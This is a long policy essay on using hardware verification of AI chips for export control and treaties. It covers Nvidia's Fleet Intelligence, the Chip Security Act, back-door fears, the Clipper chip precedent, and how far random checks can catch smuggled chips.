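| Treaty partner | Proof that the other side's chips did no forbidden work | A check that identifies or locates its own chips |
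| Customer | A chip that works without anyone else's help | Dependence on a chipmaker or foreign government |

If a company in Johor buys 1,000 chips, each with its own private key, BIS can ping them one by one to find out which are missing. If a treaty used the same system, each government would learn the approximate location and size of each of the other's data centres, which would be valuable to a military planner.

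The engineers could hide the chips' identities by giving all 1,000 the same key. A signature would then prove only that a genuine chip had replied, so a smuggler could send 999 chips to Shenzhen and leave one in Johor to answer every ping. The regulator needs to know which chip replied, but the treaty partner has to hide that information.

A treaty partner would also learn very little from the regulator's system, since it checks where chips are and not what they compute. FlexHEG would be more useful to a treaty partner, but without a chip registry or location tracking, BIS could not use it to tell whether a particular chip had reached China.

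Pings conflict most with a customer's wish for independence, because they need a live connection to someone else's servers. Proofs about workloads conflict less, because a chip could store signed logs for an inspector to check later. The customer would still depend on the chipmaker's keys and on whoever was allowed to change the rules. Some outside dependence is unavoidable, because other parties can't rely on a check that the owner completely controls.

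Engineers could put both functions in one chip and switch off location reporting for chips covered by a treaty. The rival government would then have to trust that the switch worked. Two separate systems might be easier to negotiate, though they would cost more.

Exposure-notification apps involved a similar conflict. Health authorities wanted data, users wanted some benefit for themselves, and Apple and Google wanted to avoid a scandal. The two companies could settle the conflict because they controlled the phones. Nvidia controls the firmware on its chips, but it needs export licences from the US government, and neither can make the Chinese government accept a verification scheme.

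## Would buyers adopt hardware verification without being required to?

Some buyers would adopt hardware verification voluntarily, but probably not the ones who worry regulators most. The closest thing to a trial is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's GPU-monitoring service. Nvidia offered it as an option for just under a year, then said it would become compulsory for one group of customers.

### The optional year

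Nvidia announced the service as opt-in software in December 2025, stressing benefits such as staying within power budgets, finding overheated servers and spotting parts about to fail. It made the service generally available for free in May 2026 and again promoted the monitoring. Neither announcement mentioned smuggling. Lambda, a cloud company that had tried an early version, praised the alerts and reports.

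Venue check-in attracted many users to the British app in a similar way, but some of them kept its Bluetooth exchange switched off, so they didn't help trace anyone. Fleet Intelligence largely avoids that problem, because an operator who wants the dashboard has to send Nvidia the readings. But the dashboard is less useful to a large cloud company that already monitors its own GPUs, and useless to a smuggler.

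Enrolment by honest operators would still help to catch smugglers, because it would shrink the pool of chips that inspectors need to look at. Suppose buyers abroad hold a million chips, smugglers have diverted 30,000 of them, and no diverted chip reports:

| Honest chips enrolled | Chips not reporting | Share of those that are smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 903,000 | 3.3% |
| 50% | 515,000 | 5.8% |
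| 95% | 78,500 | 38% |

At 50% enrolment, an inspector who picked silent chips at random would find that only one in 17 was smuggled. Most of the benefit comes when enrolment is nearly complete, a level no voluntary app reached.

### What share is 100,000 GPUs?

Customers have enrolled more than 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia hasn't said how many data-centre GPUs they have, so any percentage is a rough estimate. Nvidia runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service, DGX Cloud. The Fleet Intelligence figure presumably excludes those, since including them would have pushed it well above 100,000. If so, customers had enrolled fewer GPUs than Nvidia itself operates.

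By a rough calculation that counts each enrolled GPU as one H100, Fleet Intelligence covered at most about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China had 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a third of its AI computing power, so its total was about 2 million. China has less than half of the world's AI computing power, so the world had at least 4 million.

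The numerator and denominator of that fraction don't match well. Newer GPUs are much more powerful than an H100, and if each enrolled GPU counted as three H100s, the figure would be 7.5%. The 4 million also includes chips from other companies, which makes Nvidia's share look too small. However, the 4 million is a minimum and leaves out everything Nvidia sold in 2026. The true share is probably a few per cent, about the level of the less successful apps.

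That is a poor result for a free and useful product, but weak evidence that buyers rejected it. The service had been generally available for only six months, and companies are slow to install new software on servers they rent to customers. A few large operators could also account for the whole total, in which case it is a poor measure of how many companies were willing to adopt the service.

### From partner status to a sales condition

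Some of those GPUs may not have been enrolled voluntarily. On 6 November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in the region had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. A company could still refuse and go without that status. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States.

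According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and didn't list the chips covered. It also didn't say what would happen to an operator that declined, or whether the government would see the data outside formal audits. Voltgrid reads the requirement as a condition of buying, so it wouldn't cover chips that operators already own unless they ordered more.

Refusing further sales is the obvious penalty, and perhaps the only strong one. Nvidia couldn't switch off a smuggled GPU even if it found one in China, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out in 2025.

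### The part played by Megaspeed

Nvidia announced the requirement three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation for smuggling. Mollman reports that Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspecting its data centres, because Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

An optional tool would probably miss a case like Megaspeed's. Nvidia became suspicious after people visited a site, months before Fleet Intelligence existed. Megaspeed disputes the reports about its business, but a company that keeps boxes away from inspectors is unlikely to enroll them in voluntary tracking.

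It is harder to say how much the scandal caused the policy change. Nvidia had reportedly already begun to tie partner status to the tool before Huang resigned on 12 November. Other pressures that month included negotiations in Congress over a chip-tracking law and the government's new rules on remote access, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the first policy response to the scandal. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the overhaul was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The scandal probably made the change faster and broader.

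Apple and Google faced a similar decision and kept exposure notifications opt-in because they feared a privacy scandal. Nvidia made its tool compulsory when it was caught in a scandal about too little oversight. Each company's choice served its own reputation, so Nvidia's requirement might weaken if the political pressure eased.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

A law would be harder to drop. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

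The bill became slower and more flexible along the way. The *Chip Security Act* as introduced would have required exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days, and obliged exporters to report credible evidence of diversion promptly. The March 2026 version allows a year and accepts several kinds of check. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, assumes that industry lobbying lengthened the deadlines. In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a similar text as an addition to the annual defence bill. It would accept any of these as a "chip security mechanism":

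- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that it controls all of its chips and can account for them
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that the department thinks would show with significant confidence that the chip hasn't been diverted

An exporter could therefore comply without any verification by the chip itself. Rehman also objects that a "periodic" inspection need not be a surprise, so an operator might move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrive. Under the June text, the Commerce Department chooses the method and can set different requirements for different regions and buyers, although Dorsey, who supports the bill, describes it as leaving that choice to companies.

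The department would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose rules and a year to finish them. After two years it would have to assess stronger measures, such as protection against tampering, and it could take up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the first stronger measures could arrive as late as the end of 2030. Huizenga's June text would also give a reluctant administration more discretion, because it ties the first requirement to the department's own recommendations, whereas the March version required action "to the maximum extent practicable".

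The bill doesn't rule out kill switches, though supporters often say it does. It provides only that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a device from working outside a set area. A chipmaker could still add one voluntarily, and the department keeps its powers under other laws. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware. The Act therefore provides no means of introducing something like FlexHEG, and it doesn't apply to chips inside the United States.

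By early December the Act was still not law. Its supporters want it in the annual defence bill because that bill passes almost every year. Huizenga had drafted an amendment to add it to the previous year's bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but that attempt did not get it enacted. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the 2027 bill by mid-October. In November, Newsroom America reported that the Act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version. American Compass, a conservative think tank, has publicised a letter asking House leaders to keep three chip provisions that were reportedly already in a package of Senate amendments. Rehman expected the final text in December.

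### What buyers could get in return

The June text would also require the Commerce Department to tell Congress whether to relax export controls for chips that carry a security mechanism, and to develop incentives for the industry to adopt such chips.

Easier export approval would probably attract more buyers than any other available incentive. The reseller who complained to Martin about the new licences for Malaysia was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence in return for easier approval. This is one company's promise, but the company has a sale at stake, unlike the people who told survey researchers they would install an app.

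The reward is valuable only because the government imposed the licence, much as England's check-in rule gave people a reason to want the app.

Lighter audits would be a similar but smaller incentive. Nvidia says it will continue to visit customers' sites, and an operator whose chips report every day could reasonably ask for fewer visits. The saving might be modest for a company with a few large data centres. Smugglers would also have a reason to fake their reports to keep inspectors away, so some random visits would have to continue for everyone.

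Nvidia could also move enrolled buyers up the queue for new chips. Fast and Schnurr advise rewarding app users repeatedly, and queue priority fits that advice because a neocloud has to come back for each new generation. But priority should depend on whether the buyer's enrolled chips are still reporting, since a buyer could enrol them and later drop out.

Better security is the only one of these rewards that doesn't depend on the government or on scarcity. In an essay from its *Launch Sequence* collection, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that the hardware that proves compliance could also protect model weights from theft, detect sabotage of a training run, and let a cloud company prove to a customer that it was running the promised model. The essay compares this to the odometer in a used car. Before odometers, buyers couldn't tell how far a used car had been driven and were wary of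 all of them, so sellers of good cars gained from being able to prove the mileage.

Companies have a commercial reason to adopt hardware verification when the party checking is also the customer. A cloud company may win a bank's business by proving that its service is secure, and the private AI services that Apple and others already run on trusted execution environments suggest that there is demand for this. A chip owner that reports to BIS lacks this incentive because BIS isn't its customer. It might buy the security features and leave the reporting off, as some British users of the exposure-notification app did with Bluetooth, unless it couldn't separate the two.

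IFP doesn't expect the market to build such hardware by itself, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. It proposes a three-year, publicly backed programme costing about $30 million to develop a prototype. The essay's author also worked on the FlexHEG reports and so has a stake in the idea, but an enthusiast would be unlikely to understate commercial demand.

Appeals to the common good look weaker for hardware verification than they did for the apps, and even the best of the Pennsylvania emails about the apps got few recipients to click. An operator in Johor has less reason to care about American national security than a Pennsylvanian had to care about their neighbours, and the operator would also be giving information about its business to a foreign government.

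### Why one sales condition can do so much

The apps' record could make mandatory verification look harder than it is. App campaigns had to persuade tens of millions of people individually, and any of them could delete the app at any time. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and the large buyers number in the thousands at most. These buyers have lawyers and compliance departments and expect suppliers to attach conditions. Nvidia announced its requirement in one sentence of a press release. A neocloud that refuses Fleet Intelligence may have no chips to rent out, while most app users lost nothing by refusing.

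The closest match is therefore Singapore's app. The prospect of compulsion led nearly everyone there to get a device, but many infected people still didn't upload their data. A sales condition could produce the same gap between having the tool and using it. Companies might install the agent on the servers they bought this year and forget about the rest, or fail to reinstall it when they rebuilt a machine.

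Nvidia's condition, as announced, also covers only neoclouds, so it wouldn't apply to a shell company that says it wants 500 GPUs for its own research. Nor would it bind a second-hand buyer, who has made no promise to Nvidia. A law could cover resales too. Huizenga's text applies to transfers within a foreign country as well as to exports, so a Malaysian company that resold its chips to another company in Malaysia would have to follow the rules. Smugglers would ignore both the condition and the law, but honest resellers would have a reason to keep accurate records.

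### Older stock and Chinese chips

People who disliked exposure notifications could go without them, but AI companies need computing power, so the danger is that those that dislike hardware verification will buy chips without it.

If Nvidia made tracking a condition of new sales, buyers who objected could turn to its older chips already in use, which the condition wouldn't cover. If they disliked tracking enough, used H100s would sell at a premium, which would be a useful measure of that dislike. Buyers could also turn to other American suppliers, such as AMD, that Nvidia's requirement wouldn't bind. The Chip Security Act would cover Nvidia and its American rivals alike, which may be one reason for Nvidia to prefer a law to acting alone.

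Congress worries that buyers will switch to Chinese chips. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have to assess every year how well foreign chips compete with American ones. It could waive the Act's requirements if they hurt American competitiveness too much and harmed national security, and if its other export powers couldn't deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. These conditions are strict, but a chip company could still ask for a waiver each time Huawei won a large contract abroad.

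For now, few neoclouds seem likely to give up the performance of Nvidia's chips to avoid installing a free program. That would change if they thought the US government might one day switch off their chips, so the bill's language on kill switches matters for sales as well as for civil liberties.

Petrie and Aarne expect older chips to become too weak for frontier training within three or four years of a redesign, so a rule on new sales would gradually cover most of the computing power that matters. Chinese chips, the other substitute, will probably improve over the same years. A requirement that foreign buyers accept in 2027 because they have no alternative could push some of them towards Huawei by 2030, when the Act's stronger measures might only just be starting.

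## Who would trust the party that runs the checks?

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker AI chip made for the Chinese market because US rules barred the company's best ones. A back door is a hidden way for someone other than a device's owner to read or control it. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume only about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

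The regulator offered no technical evidence. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American experts had called tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. The Chip Security Act was then a two-month-old bill, and the White House had only just recommended exploring location checks. So location checks, which were meant to reassure Washington that chips weren't in China, had alarmed Beijing about chips that were there legally, before any law required the checks.

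Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. In a blog post that summer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company called a hardwired kill switch "an open invitation for disaster". It accepted features like a phone's remote wipe, because they are optional and the user controls them. Nvidia's GPU-monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, met that standard when it was opt-in. It does so less well now that neoclouds outside the United States have to use it, although it still can't switch a GPU off.

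Chinese purchases of the H20 suffered after the summons. Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, most strongly for government and national security work. Tech Newsday's *Nvidia halts production of H20 AI chip after China security warning* (2025) reported that by 24 August Nvidia had told some suppliers to suspend production.

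Back doors were probably only part of the reason. American officials had said in public that selling the H20 could slow Huawei's growth, which made many people in China suspicious of the chip. Beijing also held back the stronger H200 after Washington cleared it for sale, which Reuters' sources attributed to worry about relying on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Officials had reportedly offered some companies limited numbers for training models, which they would hardly have done if they thought the chips were being used to spy. Chinese buyers weren't frightened either, since the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year.

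Still, the two worries overlap, because a country that depends on foreign chips has more to lose if someone abroad can turn them off. Supply is uncertain even without an off switch. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

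In July 2026 Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The objection doesn't seem to have worked. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

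### The design and the factory

A chipmaker's denial can't rule out a secret back door, because a company that had one would also deny it. Anyone relying on a chip has to trust its design, the factory that made it, the keys inside it, and whoever runs the servers and can change the rules. MIRI fellow Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments to verify AI is that hardware is hard to audit.

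Nvidia keeps its designs secret for commercial reasons. Petrie and Aarne would keep the AI chip's design secret and publish only the design of FlexHEG's guarantee processor, the small processor that does the checking. This processor is simpler than a GPU and doesn't have to compete on speed, so publishing its design would give away few trade secrets. Inspectors from both sides could study the design together.

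Inspecting an open checking processor would teach a buyer little about the closed chip next to it. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, and some of these serve as a management processor that can reach everything in the GPU, including its memory. A Chinese buyer who suspected the H20 would still suspect its management processor. FlexHEG's preferred layout would help somewhat, because everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the open processor, which would make it harder for a back door to receive orders or send data out.

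A factory could also depart from the published design and add a circuit of its own. The proposed remedy is to pick finished chips at random, scan them or take them apart, and compare them with the design. How well this works depends on what the cheat needs. Suppose a factory makes a million chips:

| Rigged chips | Chance of finding one by testing 300 | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
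| 10,000 | 95% | about 300 |
| 10 | 0.3% | about 260,000 |

A state that wanted to hide a large training run would need thousands of rigged chips, so checking a modest random sample would probably expose it. A spy agency might need only ten, in the right building. Random sampling therefore protects a treaty much better than it protects a buyer from espionage, which was China's stated complaint.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two other defences. The checking logic could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure makes an added circuit easier to spot, and the user can lay out the same logic in many ways, so no one at the factory can know where to put a malicious one. Alternatively, each AI chip could carry three checking processors from different makers and act on the majority result.

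The majority rule requires someone to make the third processor. If Washington trusts one maker and Beijing another, the third maker's processor decides when the other two disagree. With only two processors, either side could stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne themselves warn that a single compromised processor might let someone sabotage the chip.

### The keys

A chip's signed reports are only as trustworthy as the chipmaker's certificate for the chip's key. Anyone who controlled the chipmaker's master key could certify a key stored on a laptop. The laptop could then sign reports that looked as if they came from a real GPU obeying the rules.

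Trust in the party that runs the checks is a modest worry for export control, because the US regulator can punish an American chipmaker that cheats. It would be a bigger worry under a treaty, because Chinese inspectors would be relying on an American company, subject to American law, to vouch for chips in American data centres.

The usual answer is to divide the power. A certificate, or a change to the rules, would count only if enough independent parties signed it. FlexHEG would handle updates in this way. With five parties, the choice of how many must sign looks like this:

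| Signatures required | Parties needed to push through a harmful change | Parties needed to block a security fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

No row in the table protects against both dangers. Two rival governments would each insist on a veto, so either could block a repair to a flaw in the other's chips, and might prefer to leave the flaw in place. The parties could agree in advance that urgent fixes need fewer signatures, but they would also have to agree on what counts as urgent.

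Petrie and Aarne also allow for updates that change who must approve later updates. This would be useful if a new country joined, but it would also let a majority permanently shut out the minority with a single vote, unless these changes needed everyone's consent.

### The servers and the rules

A chipmaker that ran the location checks would report on its own customers, and it makes money from every chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up. CSET therefore recommends that an independent operator, certified by BIS, run the landmark servers and the servers that receive the reports.

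That solves the problem between Nvidia and the US government, but a data-centre owner in Johor has a different one. Although independent of Nvidia, the operator would rely on BIS, which could withdraw its certificate. Nvidia would still write and sign the firmware that answers the pings.

An operator certified by several governments would look more neutral. But BIS would then be sharing leads about smugglers with governments whose companies might be doing the smuggling, and I doubt it would agree to that.

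The bill's supporters describe a much lighter arrangement. In *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, companies hold the location data and tell the authorities only when they have credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The text Huizenga offered in June 2026 would give officials more power. The Commerce Department could verify each exported chip's owner and location itself, keep a record of every chip's location and current user, and demand the information for that record from anyone involved in selling, shipping or guarding the chips. These powers are optional, so a cautious department might never use them.

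### Could a location check become a switch?

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. A ping leaves little room for this because the chip sends back only a signed random number, but the firmware that answers the ping could be repurposed much more easily.

Many devices run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and some can't return to an older version after an update. These protections are meant to keep attackers out, but they also prevent owners from undoing an update they dislike. Petrie and Aarne suggest that rules on AI could be enforced without new hardware by firmware that would stop a chip from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation, which they present as a relatively simple option. A foreign buyer would see such firmware as a kill switch, and it might arrive as an ordinary update.

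Fleet Intelligence already monitors usage, sending Nvidia each GPU's power use and how busy it is. CAIS Action Fund uses this to defend the bill, arguing that a rough location is less invasive than power data that could reveal when a company is training a model. That is a fair point about the location ping, but the group is also conceding that Nvidia already receives the more revealing data. Kimpson's experiments, which told training from inference by the current a GPU drew, suggest how someone might use that data, though Nvidia's readings may be too coarse for this.

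CAIS Action Fund says the Act "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware, but the June text says only that the Act doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

Drafts of the Chip Security Act have become more restrained. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which criticises an earlier version, notes that it would have had officials assess mechanisms that verify a chip's workload, slow the chip down or disable it. The June text no longer names these mechanisms. But two years after enactment, the department would still have to study ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of exported chips, which seems hard to do without knowing who is using a chip and for what. The department would have to prioritise reducing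 risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity when designing such measures, which is a real but vague safeguard.

Any later Congress could remove these limits, and Foster's planned licensing bill would go well beyond them. Existing laws can also override legal limits on data, as they overrode Singapore's promise about TraceTogether when the police wanted the records.

Pressure for new uses can come from people with good motives. Rehman wants the register of chip locations to be compulsory because it could help verify a future AI treaty, which is probably true. But customers would have handed over the information for export control, and a rival government would take the proposal as confirmation that the register had been an intelligence asset from the start.

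Limits built into the equipment would be more convincing than a statute in another country, because owners could check them. The chipmaker could publish the code that answers pings, let owners see every reply that leaves the building, and keep the reply function in a component that has no control over the rest of the chip.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's blog post holds up the Clipper chip as the warning from history. The US government introduced Clipper in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for the police to listen. It worked roughly like this:

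1. Two people with Clipper phones agreed on a fresh key for their call, and the chips encrypted the call with it.
2. Each chip also sent a short extra message, the "law enforcement access field". It contained the call's key, locked with another key unique to that chip.
3. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique key, split into two halves, with a different federal agency holding each half.
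4. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, unlock the extra message and decrypt the call.

The receiving chip refused to work unless the access field looked valid, so that users couldn't simply leave it out.

Civil-liberties groups, cryptographers and much of the computer industry opposed the plan. The encryption method was classified, so outsiders couldn't examine it properly. The government had divided each key between two holders, but both worked for the government, so this didn't reassure anyone who distrusted it.

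In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the access field. The receiving chip checked whether the field was valid using a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the other contents. There are only 65,536 possible 16-bit numbers, so a user could try random fields until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average on the device Blaze tested. The call's encryption would then work normally, but police who unlocked the field would find nonsense. The delay was too long for phone calls, but the trick was practical for stored files and email.

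Nvidia uses the Clipper chip to argue that back doors help attackers, but the flaw Blaze found in it let users escape the monitoring and keep the strong encryption. It didn't let outsiders listen to calls. For AI chips, the closer comparison is a smuggler who fakes a valid reply to a ping. A compulsory report is of little use if the device's owner can forge it.

The flaw probably mattered less than the lack of customers. Clipper was voluntary, other encryption was available, and foreign buyers had no reason to choose a phone that American police could tap. The government was the only significant customer, and by 1996 the project was effectively over.

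CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why location checks wouldn't repeat the Clipper story. Pings need no new hardware, they can't read anyone's data, and companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper was a secret government programme. The second reason is strong, since a rough location reveals much less than the contents of a phone call. The first is also a drawback, because a function added by software update can be changed the same way. The third depends on how officials use their power to keep their own register.

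Whether buyers have alternatives may matter more than any of these differences. Almost anyone in 1994 could do without a Clipper phone, but a neocloud in Malaysia can't easily do without Nvidia's chips, so it may accept terms that telephone customers refused. China is closer to the position of the telephone customers, because it has Huawei and a policy of using it.

### Would rivals accept each other's silicon?

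Beijing wouldn't accept Nvidia's assurances about the H20, and Washington would surely not accept a signed report from a Huawei chip as proof that a Chinese laboratory had kept to a treaty. Sceptics conclude that hardware verification can work inside one country or alliance but never between rivals.

The best reply is that neither side needs to trust the other's AI chips, only the device that checks them, which can be much smaller. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that could attach to an untrusted chip of any make, and suggest that separate parties might design and manufacture the processor and its sealed enclosure. The processor could be added after manufacture, so it could go onto chips a country already had, including those it used because it couldn't buy Nvidia's newest.

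The two governments could also make cheating risky by each building a batch of devices and letting the other choose at random which to install and which to take home and dismantle. Neither builder would know in advance which devices would be dismantled. To stop the builder from keeping a copy of the keys, the devices could create them after the selection, using random numbers that both sides supplied.

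Some useful devices are simple enough for this, such as an optical splitter or a clamp-on current sensor. Petrie and Aarne point to the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and note that data centres usually have the cameras already. People have apparently found ways to defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed would be much harder than defeating one in a workshop.

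Simple devices, however, can verify less. Counting a training run's operations across a whole cluster takes something like the guarantee processor, which might sit on a network card that handles up to 800 gigabits of data a second. A processor that has to encrypt and inspect traffic at that speed is simpler than a GPU but much more complex than an optical splitter, and two teams of suspicious engineers would need a long time to agree that it had no hidden functions.

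So the objection seems to apply to complicated chips but not to simple instruments. An agreement that banned all large-scale training might need little more than cameras, seals and sensors that both sides could take apart. A cap on the size of each run would require them to trust much more chip hardware.

### Proofs and plain inspections

Technology that protected privacy better didn't always earn more trust during the pandemic, when venue check-in was more popular than the Bluetooth apps. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof that an AI laboratory stayed within a limit might be more rigorous than an inspector's visit but persuade fewer people.

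Unlike app users, governments employ cryptographers who can follow the proof, but most of the people who decide whether to join or leave an agreement can't follow it themselves. A senator who hears that inspectors found a broken seal understands the problem and can look at the photograph. If a signature doesn't verify, the senator has to ask an adviser whether this means cheating or a software bug, and the adviser may not know.

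Inspection has the opposite weakness of revealing too much. An inspector walking through a data centre learns its location, size and layout, and may also be a spy. Nvidia became suspicious of Megaspeed because of boxes it wasn't allowed to look at, but a Chinese laboratory might also keep an American inspector away from its boxes only to protect its research.

The apps protected the privacy of the same people they had to convince. Under a treaty, the prover benefits from the secrecy, but a different party, the verifier, has to believe the result. Each will tend to favour the method that suits its role. Since every country would be both prover and verifier, its security services and its diplomats may want different things.

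Inspectors could check whatever a person can see, by counting the chips, examining the seals and looking for undeclared cables. Cryptographic proofs could cover the rest, such as the weights and training data, which no laboratory would show an inspector. The part that relies on cryptography would then be small, and a government that didn't trust it would still have the inspectors' count.

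## Would hardware verification catch violations, and how would anyone know?

A verification system that every party trusted would still have to catch cheats. An exposure-notification app protected someone only if six things in a row went right, and a check on AI chips depends on a similar chain. Suppose a data-centre owner in Johor secretly sells chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. The owner will suffer for it only if all of these hold:

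1. The verification system covers the chips.
2. The reports about them are genuine.
3. The measurement can tell a chip in Shenzhen from one in Johor.
4. The system raises an alert.
5. Somebody investigates.
6. A penalty follows.

Better hardware does nothing for the investigation or the penalty, as the Megaspeed case suggested.

### Why averages flatter the system

Multiplying average success rates made sense for the apps because a virus doesn't seek out people whose phones are switched off, but smugglers do look for weak routes. Suppose there are ten ways to get chips into China, and the system catches 95% of attempts by nine of them but only 5% by the tenth. If smugglers chose at random, it would catch 86% of attempts. Once they learned which route was weak, it would catch 5%, and improving the other nine wouldn't help.

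Inspections can also fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas with the right labels and serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China. One man allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

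Avellar and Grunewald, like CSET, would back up pings with site visits. They also suggest random return requests, in which BIS would pick a chip by serial number and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy. A device that fakes replies to pings wouldn't help a smuggler who had to produce the chip itself. Embassy staff would need training to spot swapped serial numbers. The burden on honest owners looks small, since data centres already remove and replace faulty GPUs.

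### Many chips give the verifier many chances

Verifiers also have an advantage that the apps lacked, because a serious violation involves many chips and they need to find only one. Suppose the checks have just a 5% chance of catching any given diverted chip. For a batch of 100:

- chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

For a batch of ten, the chance is 40%. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues by the same logic that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, since a frontier training run needs many chips.

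The formula assumes that the chances are independent. If all 100 chips sit in one building behind the same faked replies, they will probably all escape detection together, and the chance of catching any could stay near 5%. If there is a 30% chance that the smuggler has a trick that beats every ping, more pings cannot raise the chance of detection above 70%, though a different kind of check might.

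Random checks also can't show that nothing is missing. Tim Fist of IFP, interviewed in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, estimates that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's 20 million or so AI chips are where they should be. But if each inspection checked one random chip and found it in place, the verifier could be 90% confident only that fewer than about 4,600 chips were missing. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, does about 3,000 inspections a year.

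### What a small gap in coverage allows

Suppose a country has a million chips similar to Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the system covers 95% of them. Somebody gathers the other 50,000 and trains a model for 90 days. Training uses only part of a chip's rated speed, say 35%:

- 50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 1.75 × 10¹⁹ × 7.8 million seconds = about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

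That is 14 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The revoked US executive order also had a reporting rule for cloud companies' computing clusters, but according to Ansari it applied only above 10²⁰ operations per second. The hidden cluster would be rated at half that speed.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits in several proposed international agreements. The table shows how many hidden chips it would take to reach some of these limits in 90 days, on the same assumptions.

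| Size of training run | Where the figure appears | Hidden chips needed | Share of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | about 370 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | about 3,700 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | A proposed increase in the EU threshold | about 37,000 | 3.7% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two other proposed agreements | about 370,000 | 37% |

Coverage of 95% would be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations over three months, but far from enough for a limit of 10²⁵. A violator could also reach 10²⁷ by running the 50,000 chips for about 22 months.

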